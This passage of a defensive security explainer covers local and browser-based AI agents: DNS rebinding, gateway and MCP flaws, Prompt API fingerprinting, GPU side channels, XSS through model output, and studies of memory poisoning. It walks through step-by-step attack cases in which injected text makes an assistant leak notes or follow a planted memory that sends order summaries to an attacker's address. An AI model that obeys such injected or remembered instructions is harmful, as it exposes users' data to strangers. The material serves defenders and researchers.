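The scheme, host and port haven't changed, so the browser treats the request as same-origin. The request doesn't need Ollama's permission, and the script can read the reply.

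The server can still detect the trick from the request's Host header, which gives the site name from the URL. Here the header contains `hostile.example:11434`, whereas a genuine local request would contain `localhost` or `127.0.0.1`. The server can stop the attack by rejecting unfamiliar names. NCC Group, a security consultancy, demonstrated DNS rebinding against Ollama in 2024, and Ollama's developers fixed the vulnerability.

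Developers of tool servers then made the same mistake. In December 2025, the maintainers of the official MCP development kits for TypeScript and Python warned that the kits' protection against DNS rebinding was off by default. A developer who used either kit to build a local web server without authentication could have left it open to any website. New versions turned the protection on for servers on localhost.

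### Attacks on tool servers and agent gateways

MCP Inspector, an Anthropic tool that developers use to start and test MCP servers, had a more direct flaw. Part of it listened on a local port and ran whatever command a request specified. In June 2025, the security company Oligo showed that a website could send such a request and so run any program on the developer's machine. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Version 0.14.1 fixed it by requiring a random token and checking where requests came from.

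The personal agent OpenClaw had a password, but its gateway trusted local connections too much. In February 2026, Oasis Security found that a script on a website could open a WebSocket to the gateway and guess the password hundreds of times per second, because the limit on failed attempts didn't apply to connections from the same machine. Once the script had the password, it could register as a trusted device without the usual approval from the user, because the gateway approved local devices automatically. It could then give the agent tasks and read its data. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within a day.

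The attack depended on a guessable password. At 500 guesses per second, a script can try 10,000 common passwords in 20 seconds. A random 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for any script to search.

Comet also had a local MCP interface. aicentral reports that it gave access to the user's system without explicit permission, and that Perplexity disabled it without announcement after researchers published the problem in November 2025.

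### Chrome's Local Network Access permission

Browsers can block many of these attacks before they reach the local server. Since version 142, released in October 2025, Chrome has asked users for permission before letting a public website contact their machine or other devices on their home or office network. Chrome calls this permission Local Network Access, and only pages loaded over HTTPS can request it.

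Chrome checks the IP address it is about to contact, so changing the DNS answer doesn't hide the destination. The page in a DNS rebinding attack usually has to use plain HTTP, because Ollama can't supply a valid certificate for `hostile.example`. Chrome should therefore block the request without asking the user.

The first version had a large gap because it didn't cover WebSockets, which the OpenClaw attack used. Google left them for a later release.

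Brave introduced its own permission for localhost in 2023. Edge uses Chromium, so it inherits most of Chrome's work. Mozilla has built similar prompts for Firefox and released them first to a limited group of users. Safari had no equivalent permission when Chrome introduced its own, although it has traditionally blocked HTTPS pages from contacting plain HTTP servers, including local ones.

The permission also gives an agent only limited protection. Users grant it to a website without limiting it to a single port, so a site that has a good reason to contact the user's printer may be able to reach the model server too. If the note-taking page assistant uses Ollama, its users have to grant the permission, and any hostile script that gets into the notes site can then use it. Local programs don't need the permission. The developer of a local server should treat the permission as a useful extra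 layer and still check every request.

### Giving the server a way to recognise the agent

A hostile website can still reach the port, but it can't use it without a secret token. During installation, the server creates a long random token, which the user copies into the extension's settings. The extension sends the token with every request, and the server refuses requests without it.

The agent must also check where it sends the token. In an earlier OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, the control page accepted a gateway address from a link and sent the user's stored token to that address as soon as the page opened. One click on a malicious link gave the attacker the token, even if the gateway listened only on 127.0.0.1. The developers fixed this in January 2026 by requiring the user to confirm a new gateway address.

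Checks on the Host and Origin headers are still worth having because they limit the damage if a token leaks to a website. They can't replace the token, because although a browser stops pages from forging those headers, any other program on the machine can set them to any value. A program with the user's full rights may also be able to read the token, and no check on the port can prevent that.

An extension agent can use native messaging instead of an open port. The browser starts the local program and exchanges messages with it through a private channel. The program's configuration file lists the exact IDs of the extensions that may connect. Websites can't use the channel, and they can't contact the model or tool server either if it doesn't listen on a port. Installation takes more work than pointing an extension at Ollama, because the user also needs a small connecting program.

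## What can a website learn or use when the browser shares one model with every site?

When the note-taking assistant uses Chrome's built-in model, it shares that model with any other HTTPS site the user has open. Prompts don't change the model's weights, so a hostile site can't find out what the user typed into their notes by asking the model. The site can still learn something about the user's computer and use its processing power, and in principle it might pick up traces of other sites' prompts.

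### Who may call the built-in model

By default, the page in the tab and any frame from the same origin can use the Prompt API. Google requires the page to add `allow="language-model"` to a frame from another origin, such as an advertisement, before that frame can use the model. This doesn't restrict an advertiser's script that the site loads directly into its own page, because that script runs with the site's origin.

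A website can use the model only while one of its pages is open, because the API doesn't work in web workers, including the service workers that can run after a page has closed.

According to TrendAI, Chrome lets sites use the model without a permission prompt, a sign that the model is in use, or a rate limit. Google's documentation doesn't mention any of these safeguards.

The closest thing to consent is a user gesture, such as a click or key press on the page. The Prompt API's draft specification takes its privacy and security rules from another draft, *Writing Assistance APIs*, which requires a gesture only when a site's request would start a download. Once the model is on the device, a site can open a session without a gesture. MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, describes a stricter rule that requires a recent gesture for every new session. The difference is small in practice,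 because a click that closes a cookie banner would count.

Users can turn off "On-device AI" in Chrome's settings. According to Mehrotra, this deletes the model and disables every feature that depends on it. Employers have a narrower option that, according to Chromium, blocks the web interfaces but leaves Chrome's other local AI features on. Opera's permission prompt lets someone allow the note-taking assistant and refuse every other site, but neither Chrome setting does.

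### Identifying visitors by their hardware

A page can call `LanguageModel.availability()` as soon as it loads, without waiting for the user to click or type. The result shows whether the device can run the model and may show whether Chrome has already downloaded it. Trackers combine many such details into a fingerprint, which can help them recognise someone who has deleted their cookies.

In April 2026, the bot-detection company DataDome published *How Chrome’s New AI Web APIs Are Enabling Hardware Fingerprinting*, which includes measurements for the Summarizer API, which also uses Gemini Nano. Devices that could run the API produced 4% of traffic, and devices that couldn't produced 50%. The result for the other 46% was undefined, presumably because most of those browsers didn't have the API.

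Fingerprinting researchers measure such details in bits. Each bit halves the number of people a visitor could be, so about 33 bits would single out one person among 8 billion. In DataDome's sample, excluding undefined results, "can't run it" provides only 0.1 bits, while "can run it" provides 3.8. The check therefore reveals very little about most people but makes owners of powerful computers easier to pick out. Some of this information duplicates hardware details that browsers already reveal in other ways.

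The Prompt API lets a page sort devices into finer groups because the page can ask separately about text, images and audio. DataDome worked out from Chromium's source code that a device without a strong enough main processor needs about 3 GB of graphics memory for text and images, and 6 GB for audio. DataDome treats a negative result as a sign of weak hardware, but it can also mean that the disk is nearly full or the user has turned the model off.

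A page can also measure the model's speed. DataDome's test asks the model to count from 1 to 20, then times the first piece of the answer and the rest separately. The company found the speeds "relatively stable", but published no timings and called the method highly experimental. Heat, power-saving settings and other programs affect the result, so a site could plausibly use speed to recognise a type of computer, but there is much weaker evidence that it could recognise one particular computer.

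The browser can hide some of this. *Writing Assistance APIs* suggests reporting the model as "downloadable" to any site that hasn't yet opened a session, even if the model is already on the disk. This hides whether the model has been downloaded but still reveals that the device can run it. The draft also tells browsers to continue a download when a page cancels it, because sites could otherwise switch the download status back and forth to track people.

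Separate downloads for different languages could reveal more than the user's hardware. If the browser already has a translator for a minority language, a site might guess the user's background. The draft lets browsers fake a download in such cases, but a page could detect the fake by downloading another file at the same time and checking whether that file's download slows down.

Browsers don't expose the model's version to sites, but a site can send test prompts and compare the answers with those of known versions. The draft therefore recommends tying the model's version to the browser version, which sites can usually detect anyway.

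### Could one site read another's prompts?

If a browser reused intermediate results from one website's prompts for another's, as some cloud providers do between customers, a hostile site could use the same timing attack:

1. A clinic's website sends the built-in model some fixed instructions, followed by the user's question about a drug.
2. A hostile page in another tab sends the same instructions, which it has copied from the clinic's public code, and adds a guess at the start of the question.
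3. The page times the wait for the first token. A short wait suggests that the guess is right.
4. The page adds another word to the successful guess and tries again.

According to Chromium's security guidelines, side channels like this are expected when several features reuse one large model, and sessions should be suitably separate. If the clinic's intermediate results stay in its own session, the model takes the same time to process the hostile page's guess whether the guess is right or wrong.

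Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated one site recovering another's prompts from the built-in model in a shipped browser. But separate sessions share the same chip and can slow each other down, so a page that repeatedly timed a short prompt could probably tell when another site was using the model, and perhaps roughly how long the answer was.

*Writing Assistance APIs* also forbids browsers from training the model on user input or storing the input where a model could later access it. This is harder to guarantee when the operating system provides the model. In W3C's review of the Prompt API, a member of the W3C Technical Architecture Group explained that Chrome's team had avoided the operating system's model partly because it might mix inputs from different origins. Chrome's engineers have since started an Android prototype that uses the operating system's model, so they will have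 to make sure that Android keeps inputs from different sites separate.

### Attacks through shared chips

Sites still share hardware when the browser keeps their sessions apart in software. In 2021, Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* noted that Chrome handled graphics data from every origin in one process, because a separate process for each site would have used too much time and memory.

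LeftoverLocals, which Trail of Bits published in January 2024, is the best-known leak of a local model's text through a graphics chip. Some chips didn't clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers recovered about 181 MB for each query to a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy.

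The attacker needed a native program on the same machine. A web page couldn't carry out the attack, because browsers add memory checks to the graphics code that pages supply. The flaw affected some chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The manufacturers fixed some products, but Apple's M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable at publication. AMD planned a protection that administrators would have to turn on.

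Other attacks in 2024 did work from a web page. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and the University of Rennes used WebGPU to fill part of a graphics chip's cache, a small store of recently used data, and then timed reading their own data back. Slow reads meant that another program had pushed their data out. They tested 11 desktop graphics chips and, on the Nvidia ones, detected the timing of a user's keystrokes with scores of 82–98% on a measure that counts both missed keystrokes and false alarms. They also recovered a complete encryption key in six minutes from a program that encrypted data on the graphics chip.

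Ferguson, Wilson and Naghibijouybari used a similar method on Intel's integrated graphics to identify which of 100 popular websites the user was opening, with 90% precision. They built their own timer from the chip's hardware, so less precise browser clocks wouldn't have been enough to stop them. Neither attack recovered text from a language model.

More recent attacks did recover text, but from native programs. Each time a model reads or writes a token, it looks up that token's row in a table, which brings the row into the processor's cache. In 2025, Zibo Gao and colleagues watched which rows became faster to read and reconstructed conversations with local Llama, Falcon and Gemma models. Measured by the edits needed to correct them, the reconstructed answers differed from the originals by 5.2% on average and the prompts by 17.3%. The spying program needed no special privileges and did not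 interact with the model.

Adiletta and Sunar used the same kind of lookup in another 2025 attack. They recovered 80–90% of a secret key from a single run, but only about 40% of ordinary English text, because they could watch only some of the vocabulary at once.

These attacks remove a piece of shared memory from the cache and then check whether the model has loaded it again. A web page can't use the processor instruction for this and has no shared copy of Chrome's model file. It would have to use something closer to the 2024 WebGPU method, which reveals much less detail. Recovering a built-in model's text from a web page is therefore a reasonable concern for researchers, but the demonstrated attacks all require a program already running on the device.

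### Using the visitor's computer

A website can also use a visitor's computer to answer other people's prompts. Its server would send the prompts to the visitor's open tab, which would run them on the built-in model and return the answers. Sites once used visitors' processors to mine cryptocurrency in much the same way. Before browsers supplied a model, a site had to send each visitor gigabytes of weights to do this.

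A site would make little profit by running its own prompts on visitors' computers. At 40 tokens per second, a ten-minute visit would produce 24,000 tokens. If a cloud provider charged 10 cents per million tokens for a similar model, that work would be worth about a quarter of a cent. A laptop that drew an extra 40 watts would use about a tenth of a 60 watt-hour battery in that time. To make much money, a site would need very many visitors, or pages that people leave open all day. Some operators might care more about having no provider that could log their prompts or close their account.

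W3C's Technical Architecture Group warned about this use of visitors' computers in a review in August 2025. Google's Domenic Denicola replied that the review contained several errors, including quotations that didn't appear in the proposal, and suggested that an AI had written the review. The group apologised and withdrew it the next day. But the worry was genuine, since a member had called it a major concern at a meeting the week before.

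Denicola pointed out that *Writing Assistance APIs* already had a section on shared resources. It tells browsers to stop one page from interfering too much with another, for example when a background tab calls the model in a tight loop, but it does less to protect the visitor's battery. The section suggests queues, rate limits and abuse detection without requiring any of them. Voss also notes that Chrome has no quota on the tokens each site may use.

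The draft lets an overloaded browser refuse a request with an error, and a hostile page might try to cause that error by keeping the model busy. If the note-taking assistant uses the built-in model to check risky tool calls, it should block a call if the check returns an error. Otherwise, the page could disable the check.

### The dispute over the Prompt API

Mozilla's main objections to the API are about competition and compatibility. Mozilla engineer Jake Archibald warned of "severe negative consequences", according to CyberInsider. If developers tune their prompts to Gemini Nano, even a better model might struggle to compete. Mozilla also objected to a web feature coming with a company's terms of use. Google used to tell developers in its documentation to acknowledge its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI before using the API, but had removed that sentence by August.

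Google argues that a shared model saves users bandwidth and disk space and is much easier for developers to use than one of their own. Its engineers say that developers can cope with variation between models, and that the API lets a site require a strict output format. In W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of a May 28 meeting, Google's Reilly Grant ruled out letting sites choose the model, because a site could then find out which models the user had installed.

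Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla suggested that each browser download one of several models, so that developers couldn't depend on the quirks of any one model. This would probably help with compatibility, but it would make fingerprinting easier. If a browser picked one of four models at random, a website could use test prompts to learn up to two more bits of information about the user.

Chromium's API owners, who approve new web features, had already accepted the API for Chrome 148 when Microsoft's Alex Russell asked Google to return it to a trial. They kept it enabled, but later agreed that there was "significant cause for concern" about compatibility. They asked Google to plan for an open test suite, an open-source implementation, public reports of problems after model updates, and API changes, even ones that would break existing sites.

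On June 11, W3C's community group decided that browsers must use a permissively licensed model that comes from the browser or the operating system, but left the exact criteria for later. The rule should make it easier for small browsers to offer the API. It doesn't stop developers from tuning their prompts to Google's model, and may encourage them to do so if every browser adopts that model.

### When a site downloads its own model

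An agent that supplies its own model avoids most of the sharing:

| | Built-in model | Model that one site downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Any HTTPS page | Scripts on that site |
| What other sites can learn | Whether the device can run it, its version and perhaps its download status | Normally nothing about the download, because browsers separate sites' storage |
| Separation of prompts | Depends on how the browser manages sessions | The model runs in the site's own worker |
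| Attacks through the chip's cache | Possible in principle | Possible in principle |
| Cost to the user | One download of about 4 GB | A separate download for every site |

*Writing Assistance APIs* describes a separate download for each site as the simplest way to protect privacy, though separate downloads take more time, bandwidth and disk space. *Models belong in every browser*, from Web Models API, proposes a compromise in which sites share the weights but the user grants, and can revoke, each site's access to each model. If the browser asked the user before revealing whether a model was installed, sites couldn't check for it secretly.

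A site with its own model can use WebGPU to measure the visitor's hardware or run computations on it, so turning off the Prompt API doesn't prevent either. But a developer who supplies the model controls where it runs. The draft allows a browser to implement these interfaces with a cloud service, and the API doesn't indicate to the page whether the browser is using one. Gemini Nano runs on the device in Chrome, but a developer who promises that notes never leave the computer would have to check where the model runs in each browser that supplies it.

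## Who can read what the agent stores on the device?

A local agent stores on the user's disk much of what a cloud provider would hold. The note-taking assistant keeps the user's notes and conversations, a search index of their documents, the instructions it was told to remember and perhaps the model's weights. A hybrid version may also store an API key, a secret string that gives access to the user's account with a model provider. Any script running on the notes site can read nearly all of this, and so can anyone with an unencrypted copy of the disk.

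### Where the data is and which code can read it

| Storage | What the assistant might keep there | Code that can read it |
|---|---|---|
| localStorage, a small store for text | Settings, remembered instructions, an API key | Scripts on the notes site, and extensions with access to that site |
| IndexedDB | Notes, conversations, the search index | The same |
| Origin private file system, for large files | Weights, a large search index | The same |
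| The extension's own IndexedDB | Notes, conversations, the search index | The extension's background script and its own pages |
| `chrome.storage.local` | Settings, an API key | The same, and by default the scripts that the extension places in web pages |
| `chrome.storage.sync` | Settings | The same as `chrome.storage.local`, on every Chrome browser where the user syncs |
| `chrome.storage.session` | An API key for the current session | The extension's background script and its own pages |

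The first three rows apply to the page assistant and the others to the extension agent.

A website's storage belongs to its whole origin. W3C's *Web Cryptography Level 2* (2025) warns that applications at different paths on one host share it. If the developer publishes the assistant at `tools.example/notes` and a game at `tools.example/game`, a malicious script in the game can read the assistant's notes. Giving the assistant its own host name prevents this.

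Each extension has an origin of its own, so other extensions can't directly read its data, as *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) explains. The weak point is the scripts that the extension places in web pages. Chrome for Developers' *chrome.storage* says that these scripts can read the local and sync areas by default. A hostile page that has taken over its own process could use that access too. The developer can remove it with one line:

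```
chrome.storage.local.setAccessLevel({ accessLevel: "TRUSTED_CONTEXTS" });
```

Clearing the browser's site data deletes the page assistant's notes, but according to Chrome for Developers' *Storage and cookies*, it does not delete an extension's storage. An extension agent therefore needs its own "delete everything" button.

The search index needs as much protection as the documents. To search by meaning, the assistant splits each document into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The index usually contains the passages too, but the embeddings alone can reveal what they say. In 2023, researchers at Cornell University reconstructed 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. When the user deletes a document, the assistant should also delete its index entries. If the assistant trains its model on the user's notes, the new weights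 may contain personal information, and Chromium's guidelines say to treat them like other sensitive data.

### People who get the computer or a copy of its files

Browsers keep all of this, except the session area, in a profile folder inside the user's home directory. Somé and Durumeric (2025), in *User Profiles*, found that Chrome encrypts cookies and saved passwords on disk, while Firefox encrypts only the passwords. Neither encrypts browsing history or, normally, IndexedDB. Vasilyev (2023), in *Clarifications regarding chrome.storage security*, quotes Google's documentation at the time, which warned against keeping confidential data in the local and sync areas because Chrome didn't encrypt them.

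Someone with a separate account on the computer usually can't open the profile folder, although an administrator can. Someone who shares the user's account can open the assistant and read the notes. Separate browser profiles don't prevent this, because anyone using the account can switch between them.

A thief can copy the folder from an unencrypted disk. Full-disk encryption, which Windows and macOS both offer, prevents this if the computer is off when the thief takes it. Backup software often copies the whole home directory, so an online backup may put the user's private notes on a company's server. Chrome sync copies much less, because the sync area holds only about 100 KB and Chrome doesn't sync websites' databases.

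Programs running with the user's rights can access the folder directly, and websites can sometimes access it too. Chromium browsers have a File System Access API, which lets a page read and change files in a folder that the user selects. The browser blocks access to certain sensitive folders, but Somé and Durumeric showed that a malicious site could still use the API to compromise browser data.

### How one injected script gets the whole history

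A script injected into the page assistant is a bigger threat to most users than a stolen laptop, because the attacker can be anywhere. MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)* explains that the injected code can do anything the site's own code can, including reading local storage.

The model's output can create this flaw if the developer displays it as HTML:

1. A malicious review on the shop's order page tells the model to include `<img src="x" onerror="...">` in its answer, with the attacker's code in place of the dots.
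2. The user pastes the page into the assistant and asks for a summary. The model copies the tag into its answer.
3. The assistant adds the answer to the page using `innerHTML`, which makes the browser treat the text as HTML.
4. The browser can't find an image called "x", so it runs the code in `onerror`.
5. The code opens IndexedDB and reads every note and conversation.

A script running on the site can read the site's whole database, because the browser doesn't restrict access by conversation. That includes a chat from two years ago that the model would never have needed for the current task. The script can also change the agent's notes. With prompt injection alone, the attacker could get only what was in the prompt or what the model's tools could fetch.

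The attack can repeat because the assistant saves its answer in the chat history, so the code runs again whenever the user reopens that conversation. PortSwigger's *DOM-based HTML5-storage manipulation* describes the same danger in ordinary web applications that store an attacker's text and later process it unsafely.

The simplest fix is to replace `innerHTML` with `textContent`, which Y-Security's *HTML5 Security Cheat Sheet* recommends because the browser then displays tags as plain text. This also makes any malicious answers already in the history harmless. Developers who want bold text and lists can run the answer through a sanitiser, a library that removes scripts and dangerous attributes. The sanitiser has to process the whole answer so far each time new text arrives, since a dangerous tag may be split between two pieces.

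The Content Security Policy given earlier for the note-taking page would also have stopped this attack, because it allows scripts only from the site's own files, which blocks code inside an `onerror` attribute. Chrome applies a similar rule to an extension's own pages by default. For more protection, the developer can display answers in a sandboxed frame with no access to the site's storage. Running the model in a web worker, as SitePoint recommends, prevents the model's code from directly accessing the page's contents, but a worker on the same origin can still open IndexedDB.

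### What encryption in the browser protects

The assistant can encrypt its database using Web Crypto, the browser's standard encryption interface. The protection depends on where the key comes from.

The assistant can derive the key from a passphrase that the user types each time they open it. A deliberately slow function, such as PBKDF2, combines the passphrase with a random value to produce the key, which the assistant keeps only in memory. The disk and any backups then contain the notes only in encrypted form.

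A thief can still copy the files and guess the passphrase on another computer. At 10,000 guesses per second, trying a million common passwords would take less than two minutes. Guessing a passphrase of four words chosen at random from a list of 7,776 would take about 5,800 years on average. A user who forgets the passphrase loses the notes, because no company has a copy of it or can reset it.

The other option is a non-extractable key. The browser generates it, and the site's scripts can use it to encrypt and decrypt but can't read the key itself. The assistant can store it in IndexedDB, so the user doesn't have to remember anything. But this offers little protection against a thief, because W3C doesn't guarantee that the browser encrypts the key on the disk. Someone who copies the whole profile may get both the notes and the key.

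Non-extractable keys mainly stop a malicious script from copying the key and using it elsewhere, for example on a backup that the attacker steals later. However, W3C points out that a script can pass the key object to a page on the attacker's site, and that page can then use the key whenever the browser visits it.

| Who wants the notes | Non-extractable key | Key from a strong passphrase |
|---|---|---|
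| A script in the page while the assistant is open | Can read them | Can read them once the user has typed the passphrase |
| Someone using the same account | Can open the assistant and read them | Can't read them while the assistant is locked |
| A thief with an unencrypted disk | May be able to recover the key and read them | Can't read them |
| Someone with a backup of the profile | May be able to recover the key and read them | Can't read them |

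Neither kind of key stops an injected script while the assistant is open, because the script can call the assistant's decryption function without seeing the key. Locking the assistant after a few idle minutes gives the script less time, but a script still in the page can wait for the user to unlock the assistant again or display a fake passphrase box. Encryption is worth adding to protect data on lost laptops and in backups, but it can't replace safe handling of the model's output.

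### API keys that users supply

Users can read a web app's code, so a developer can't safely put their own API key in it. Many hybrid agents that have no server therefore ask each user to supply their own key. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes one such agent, a browser extension that helps researchers choose papers for systematic reviews. The extension keeps encrypted API keys in its storage and sends the papers' titles and abstracts, or their PDFs, to the model's provider.

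Encryption protects an API key about as well as it protects the notes. A passphrase keeps the API key from someone who steals the disk. But the provider normally expects the unencrypted API key with every request, so the assistant has to decrypt it before each call, and an injected script can do the same. Making the encryption key non-extractable doesn't help, because the script can still read the decrypted API key. The attacker can then use the account from another computer, long after the user has closed the tab.

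Another extension may be able to copy the API key without reading storage. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* describes how extensions with the right permissions can read outgoing web requests. If the page assistant sends the key from the notes site, such an extension can copy it from the request.

An extension agent can reduce these risks by keeping the key in its background script and making requests from there, so the scripts it places in web pages never receive the key. It can also store the key in the session area, which Chrome keeps only in memory, but the user then has to enter the key again after each restart. Users should create a separate API key for the assistant, with a low spending limit if the provider allows one. Unlike a stolen conversation, a stolen key becomes useless once the user cancels it.

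### Instructions that stay in memory

An attacker can also exploit the agent's storage without reading it. Suppose the note-taking assistant saves the user's preferences between conversations. A malicious review contains an instruction to remember that the user always wants order summaries sent to a certain address, and the assistant saves this. A week later, the user asks for a summary of a different order, and the assistant loads the false preference and sends the summary to that address. The review is no longer in the prompt, so a defence that looks for outside text in the current conversation may miss the attack.

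*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step of this attack on six large models. The tests used 700 pairs, each matching a document, such as a news article, code or a legal filing, with a false memory to plant. Some memories concerned the user's tastes or beliefs, and others were meant to change how an agent used its tools.

When the model controlled its own memory, the attack planted false preferences and beliefs in 64–99.8% of attempts, depending on the model. It planted memories about tool use in 81–97% of attempts on four models, but in 67% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

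The researchers then started new conversations with agents that had tools. A separate model that picked out relevant memories retrieved the false one 94–98% of the time when the user's request was on a related subject, and 13–18% of the time otherwise. Once a related memory was in the prompt, the agents acted on it in 60–89% of tests. The full attack, from the document to the later action, succeeded in 3–66% of tests with related requests and at most 5% with unrelated ones.

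These tests probably overstate the danger to someone who has used an assistant for months. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly criticises the testing of an earlier attack, which planted its memories over 95% of the time, for using largely idealised conditions.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used longer and more realistic histories in *MemoryDojo*. They put one malicious instruction in a tool's result, had the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and compared five memory systems. With attacks tuned to each system, the agent later followed the instruction at least once in 30–71% of runs. When the agent switched between kinds of work and its memory already contained about 50 ordinary conversations, this fell to 0–45%, and the agent followed the instruction in at most about 5% of later tasks. Older memories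 evidently weaken the effect of the false one, but an attacker who wants a single bank transfer needs only one success.

Deleting a false memory may not end the attack, because the agent may have already acted on it and saved records that repeat the instruction. In one system, A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the attack drew at least partly on such records.

The design of an agent's memory greatly affects how easily it can be poisoned. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that the attack was more effective when the memory kept whole passages of text than when it split them into separate facts. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two personal agents and found Hermes easier to poison than OpenClaw. Hermes puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. A small local assistant might well do the same, because this is the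 easiest method to program.

Warnings in the prompt are an unreliable defence. Pulipaka and colleagues used automated search to find a warning that cut the success rate of attacks planting false tastes and beliefs on Kimi K2.6 from 95% to 6%. When they let the attack adapt to the warning, the rate rose to 65%. The main tests by Pulipaka's and Yang's groups used models too large to run in a browser, so developers would have to separately test the smaller model they plan to use.

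Ordinary code offers a firmer defence. The assistant can withdraw the tool that saves memories as soon as a conversation contains text from a web page, so that only the user's own words can create a lasting instruction. If this is too strict, the assistant can instead show the user the exact text and source of each new memory, and save it only after they agree. Keeping the source and date with every memory, including those the assistant creates from older ones, lets the user delete everything that came from the shop in one step. A memory should never count as permission, so the assistant should still ask before it sends a summary to a new address, even if it has a stored memory that the user wants this.

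These precautions matter more when there is no operator. Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that companies were planting memories in people's assistants to get their products recommended. The developer of a local agent can't see its users' memories, so nobody could notice the same odd preference appearing on thousands of devices.

### What the developer cannot hide from the user

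The attacks discussed so far target the user, but some developers also want to protect the assistant from its user. For example, they may want to keep the weights or system prompt secret, or limit free users to ten summaries a day. They can't reliably enforce any of this on a computer the user controls.

According to Chromium's guidelines, Chrome can't prevent users from seeing a model's weights or predictions. SitePoint notes that a web app's system prompt is in its JavaScript, where anyone can read it with the browser's developer tools. The user can also edit the code as it runs. If the assistant counts free summaries in localStorage, the user can reset the count to zero. The user can remove a safety filter in the page just as easily, so the filter works only for users who choose to keep it.

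Phone apps have had this problem for longer. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study of more than 200,000 Android apps in which researchers extracted 16,500 models. In another study, an automated tool called DeMistify ran the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%) outside the apps' control. Encryption and scrambled code often failed to prevent this, because an app has to turn the model into a usable form before running it. Most of the models were small and made for tasks such as recognising images. A page assistant's weights are probably easier to copy, since the browser downloads and stores them as files.

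Compiling a model into a form that is hard to read doesn't keep it secret for long either. One tool in the review converted 93% of 244 compiled models back into a form that researchers could study. Inputs crafted with the converted models fooled the originals 89% of the time, compared with 10% for inputs crafted without seeing inside the models. A developer should therefore assume that attackers have an exact copy of the model, and shouldn't rely on a secret prompt or filter to stop them.

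The stronger protections in the review run part of the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that even the operating system can't read. Some designs keep a small but essential part of the model there and leave the rest outside, where it is of little use alone. Web pages have no standard way to use such an area, so these designs don't help a browser agent today. About a third of the attack papers in the review dealt with inputs crafted to fool a model, but none of the defence papers addressed them.

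The lack of secrecy matters little for the note-taking assistant. It can use an open-weight model, which anyone may download, and its system prompt needn't contain anything confidential. A developer who has to enforce a limit, such as a paid subscription, needs a server, but that server can check the subscription without receiving any notes. When a limit protects other people, the server that holds what it protects should enforce it. For example, the shop's server must check a refund request even if the assistant on the customer's laptop has already checked it.

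## Where do browser makers draw the line, and is malware on the device in scope?

A program running in the user's account has as much control over a local agent as the user does. Chrome and Edge exclude malware on the device from their threat models, and the developer of a local agent has to decide whether to do the same.

### What Chrome excludes

Under Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, Google does not treat an attack as a security bug in Chrome if the attacker has logged in to the device as the user. The FAQ also excludes attacks by a remote attacker whose program runs in the user's account, because that program "can do anything you can do". It can replace Chrome's own files, read all the user's data and email it to the attacker. It could also alter any check Google added to stop it. According to the FAQ, every application has this problem.

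Google may still accept a report if an attacker can use part of Chrome, such as its updater, to gain more privileges than the user's account has. For people worried about theft or shared computers, the FAQ recommends full-disk encryption, a separate account for each person, a screen lock and saving less data in the browser.

Chrome's definition of a security bug also excludes some problems unrelated to malware. Google would class it as a privacy bug if a website used the built-in model to fingerprint its visitors, and as abuse or a stability problem if a website kept the model so busy that Chrome stopped responding. Google may fix either, but its security reward programme doesn't pay for such reports.

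### Chrome's rules for AI features

The FAQ now has a section on Chrome's own AI features, such as Gemini. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* calls it the first set of security rules Google has published for AI in Chrome.

These rules don't count misleading or unsafe output, or a web page's influence on an answer, as a vulnerability. This holds even if the page uses invisible text, because Google says no filter can catch all of it. A link that would leak data if the user followed it doesn't count either, since web pages can already show people such links.

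Indirect prompt injection may become a security issue when it causes unintended actions or leaks information. Parker says Google will pay up to $20,000 for attacks that breach the agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News (2025) reports that these attacks include injections that make the agent take a rogue action without confirmation, or send out sensitive data without giving the user an effective chance to refuse.

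The table applies the rules to five events, as if the note-taking assistant were one of Chrome's own features.

| Event | Security bug? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A review on the order page makes the assistant report the wrong delivery date | No | Page content may influence answers |
| The user pastes the order page into the assistant, and a review makes it delete old notes | Probably not | Chrome trusts what users enter, including text they copy from websites |
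| The extension agent reads the order page in its tab, and a review makes it send the user's email to a stranger without asking | Probably | An injection caused a leak |
| An answer contains an attacker's script, which runs in the assistant's panel | Probably | The panel should have removed the script |
| Malware on the laptop copies the notes database | No | The malware runs as the user |

The rule about pasted text would be a bad one for the page assistant. Users have to paste in any outside page, so the rule would exclude from scope the main way hostile text reaches the assistant. A developer could instead provide a separate box for pasted pages, so that the program treats their text as untrusted and withdraws the risky tools.

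The wrong delivery date could also matter to someone who stays home for a parcel. Google's rules determine which reports go to its security team, and a problem they exclude can still be worth fixing.

### Edge's reasoning and its plaintext passwords

Microsoft gives much the same reasons for Edge. Its *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* responds to common reports, including one from people who open the password database on their own computer and find their own passwords. Microsoft answers that browsers exist to protect people from threats on the internet. Windows only loosely isolates programs run by the same user, so an ordinary program can run its own code inside Edge. Microsoft therefore calls the encryption of saved passwords a deterrent and not a hard security boundary.

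Microsoft did accept one bug that looked like a local attack. Edge saved an installer in the Downloads folder before running it. A website could have made the browser download a malicious file to the same folder, and the installer might then have loaded that file. This attack would have started on the internet, and Edge is supposed to protect people from such attacks. If malware already on the computer had put the file there, Microsoft would presumably have rejected the report.

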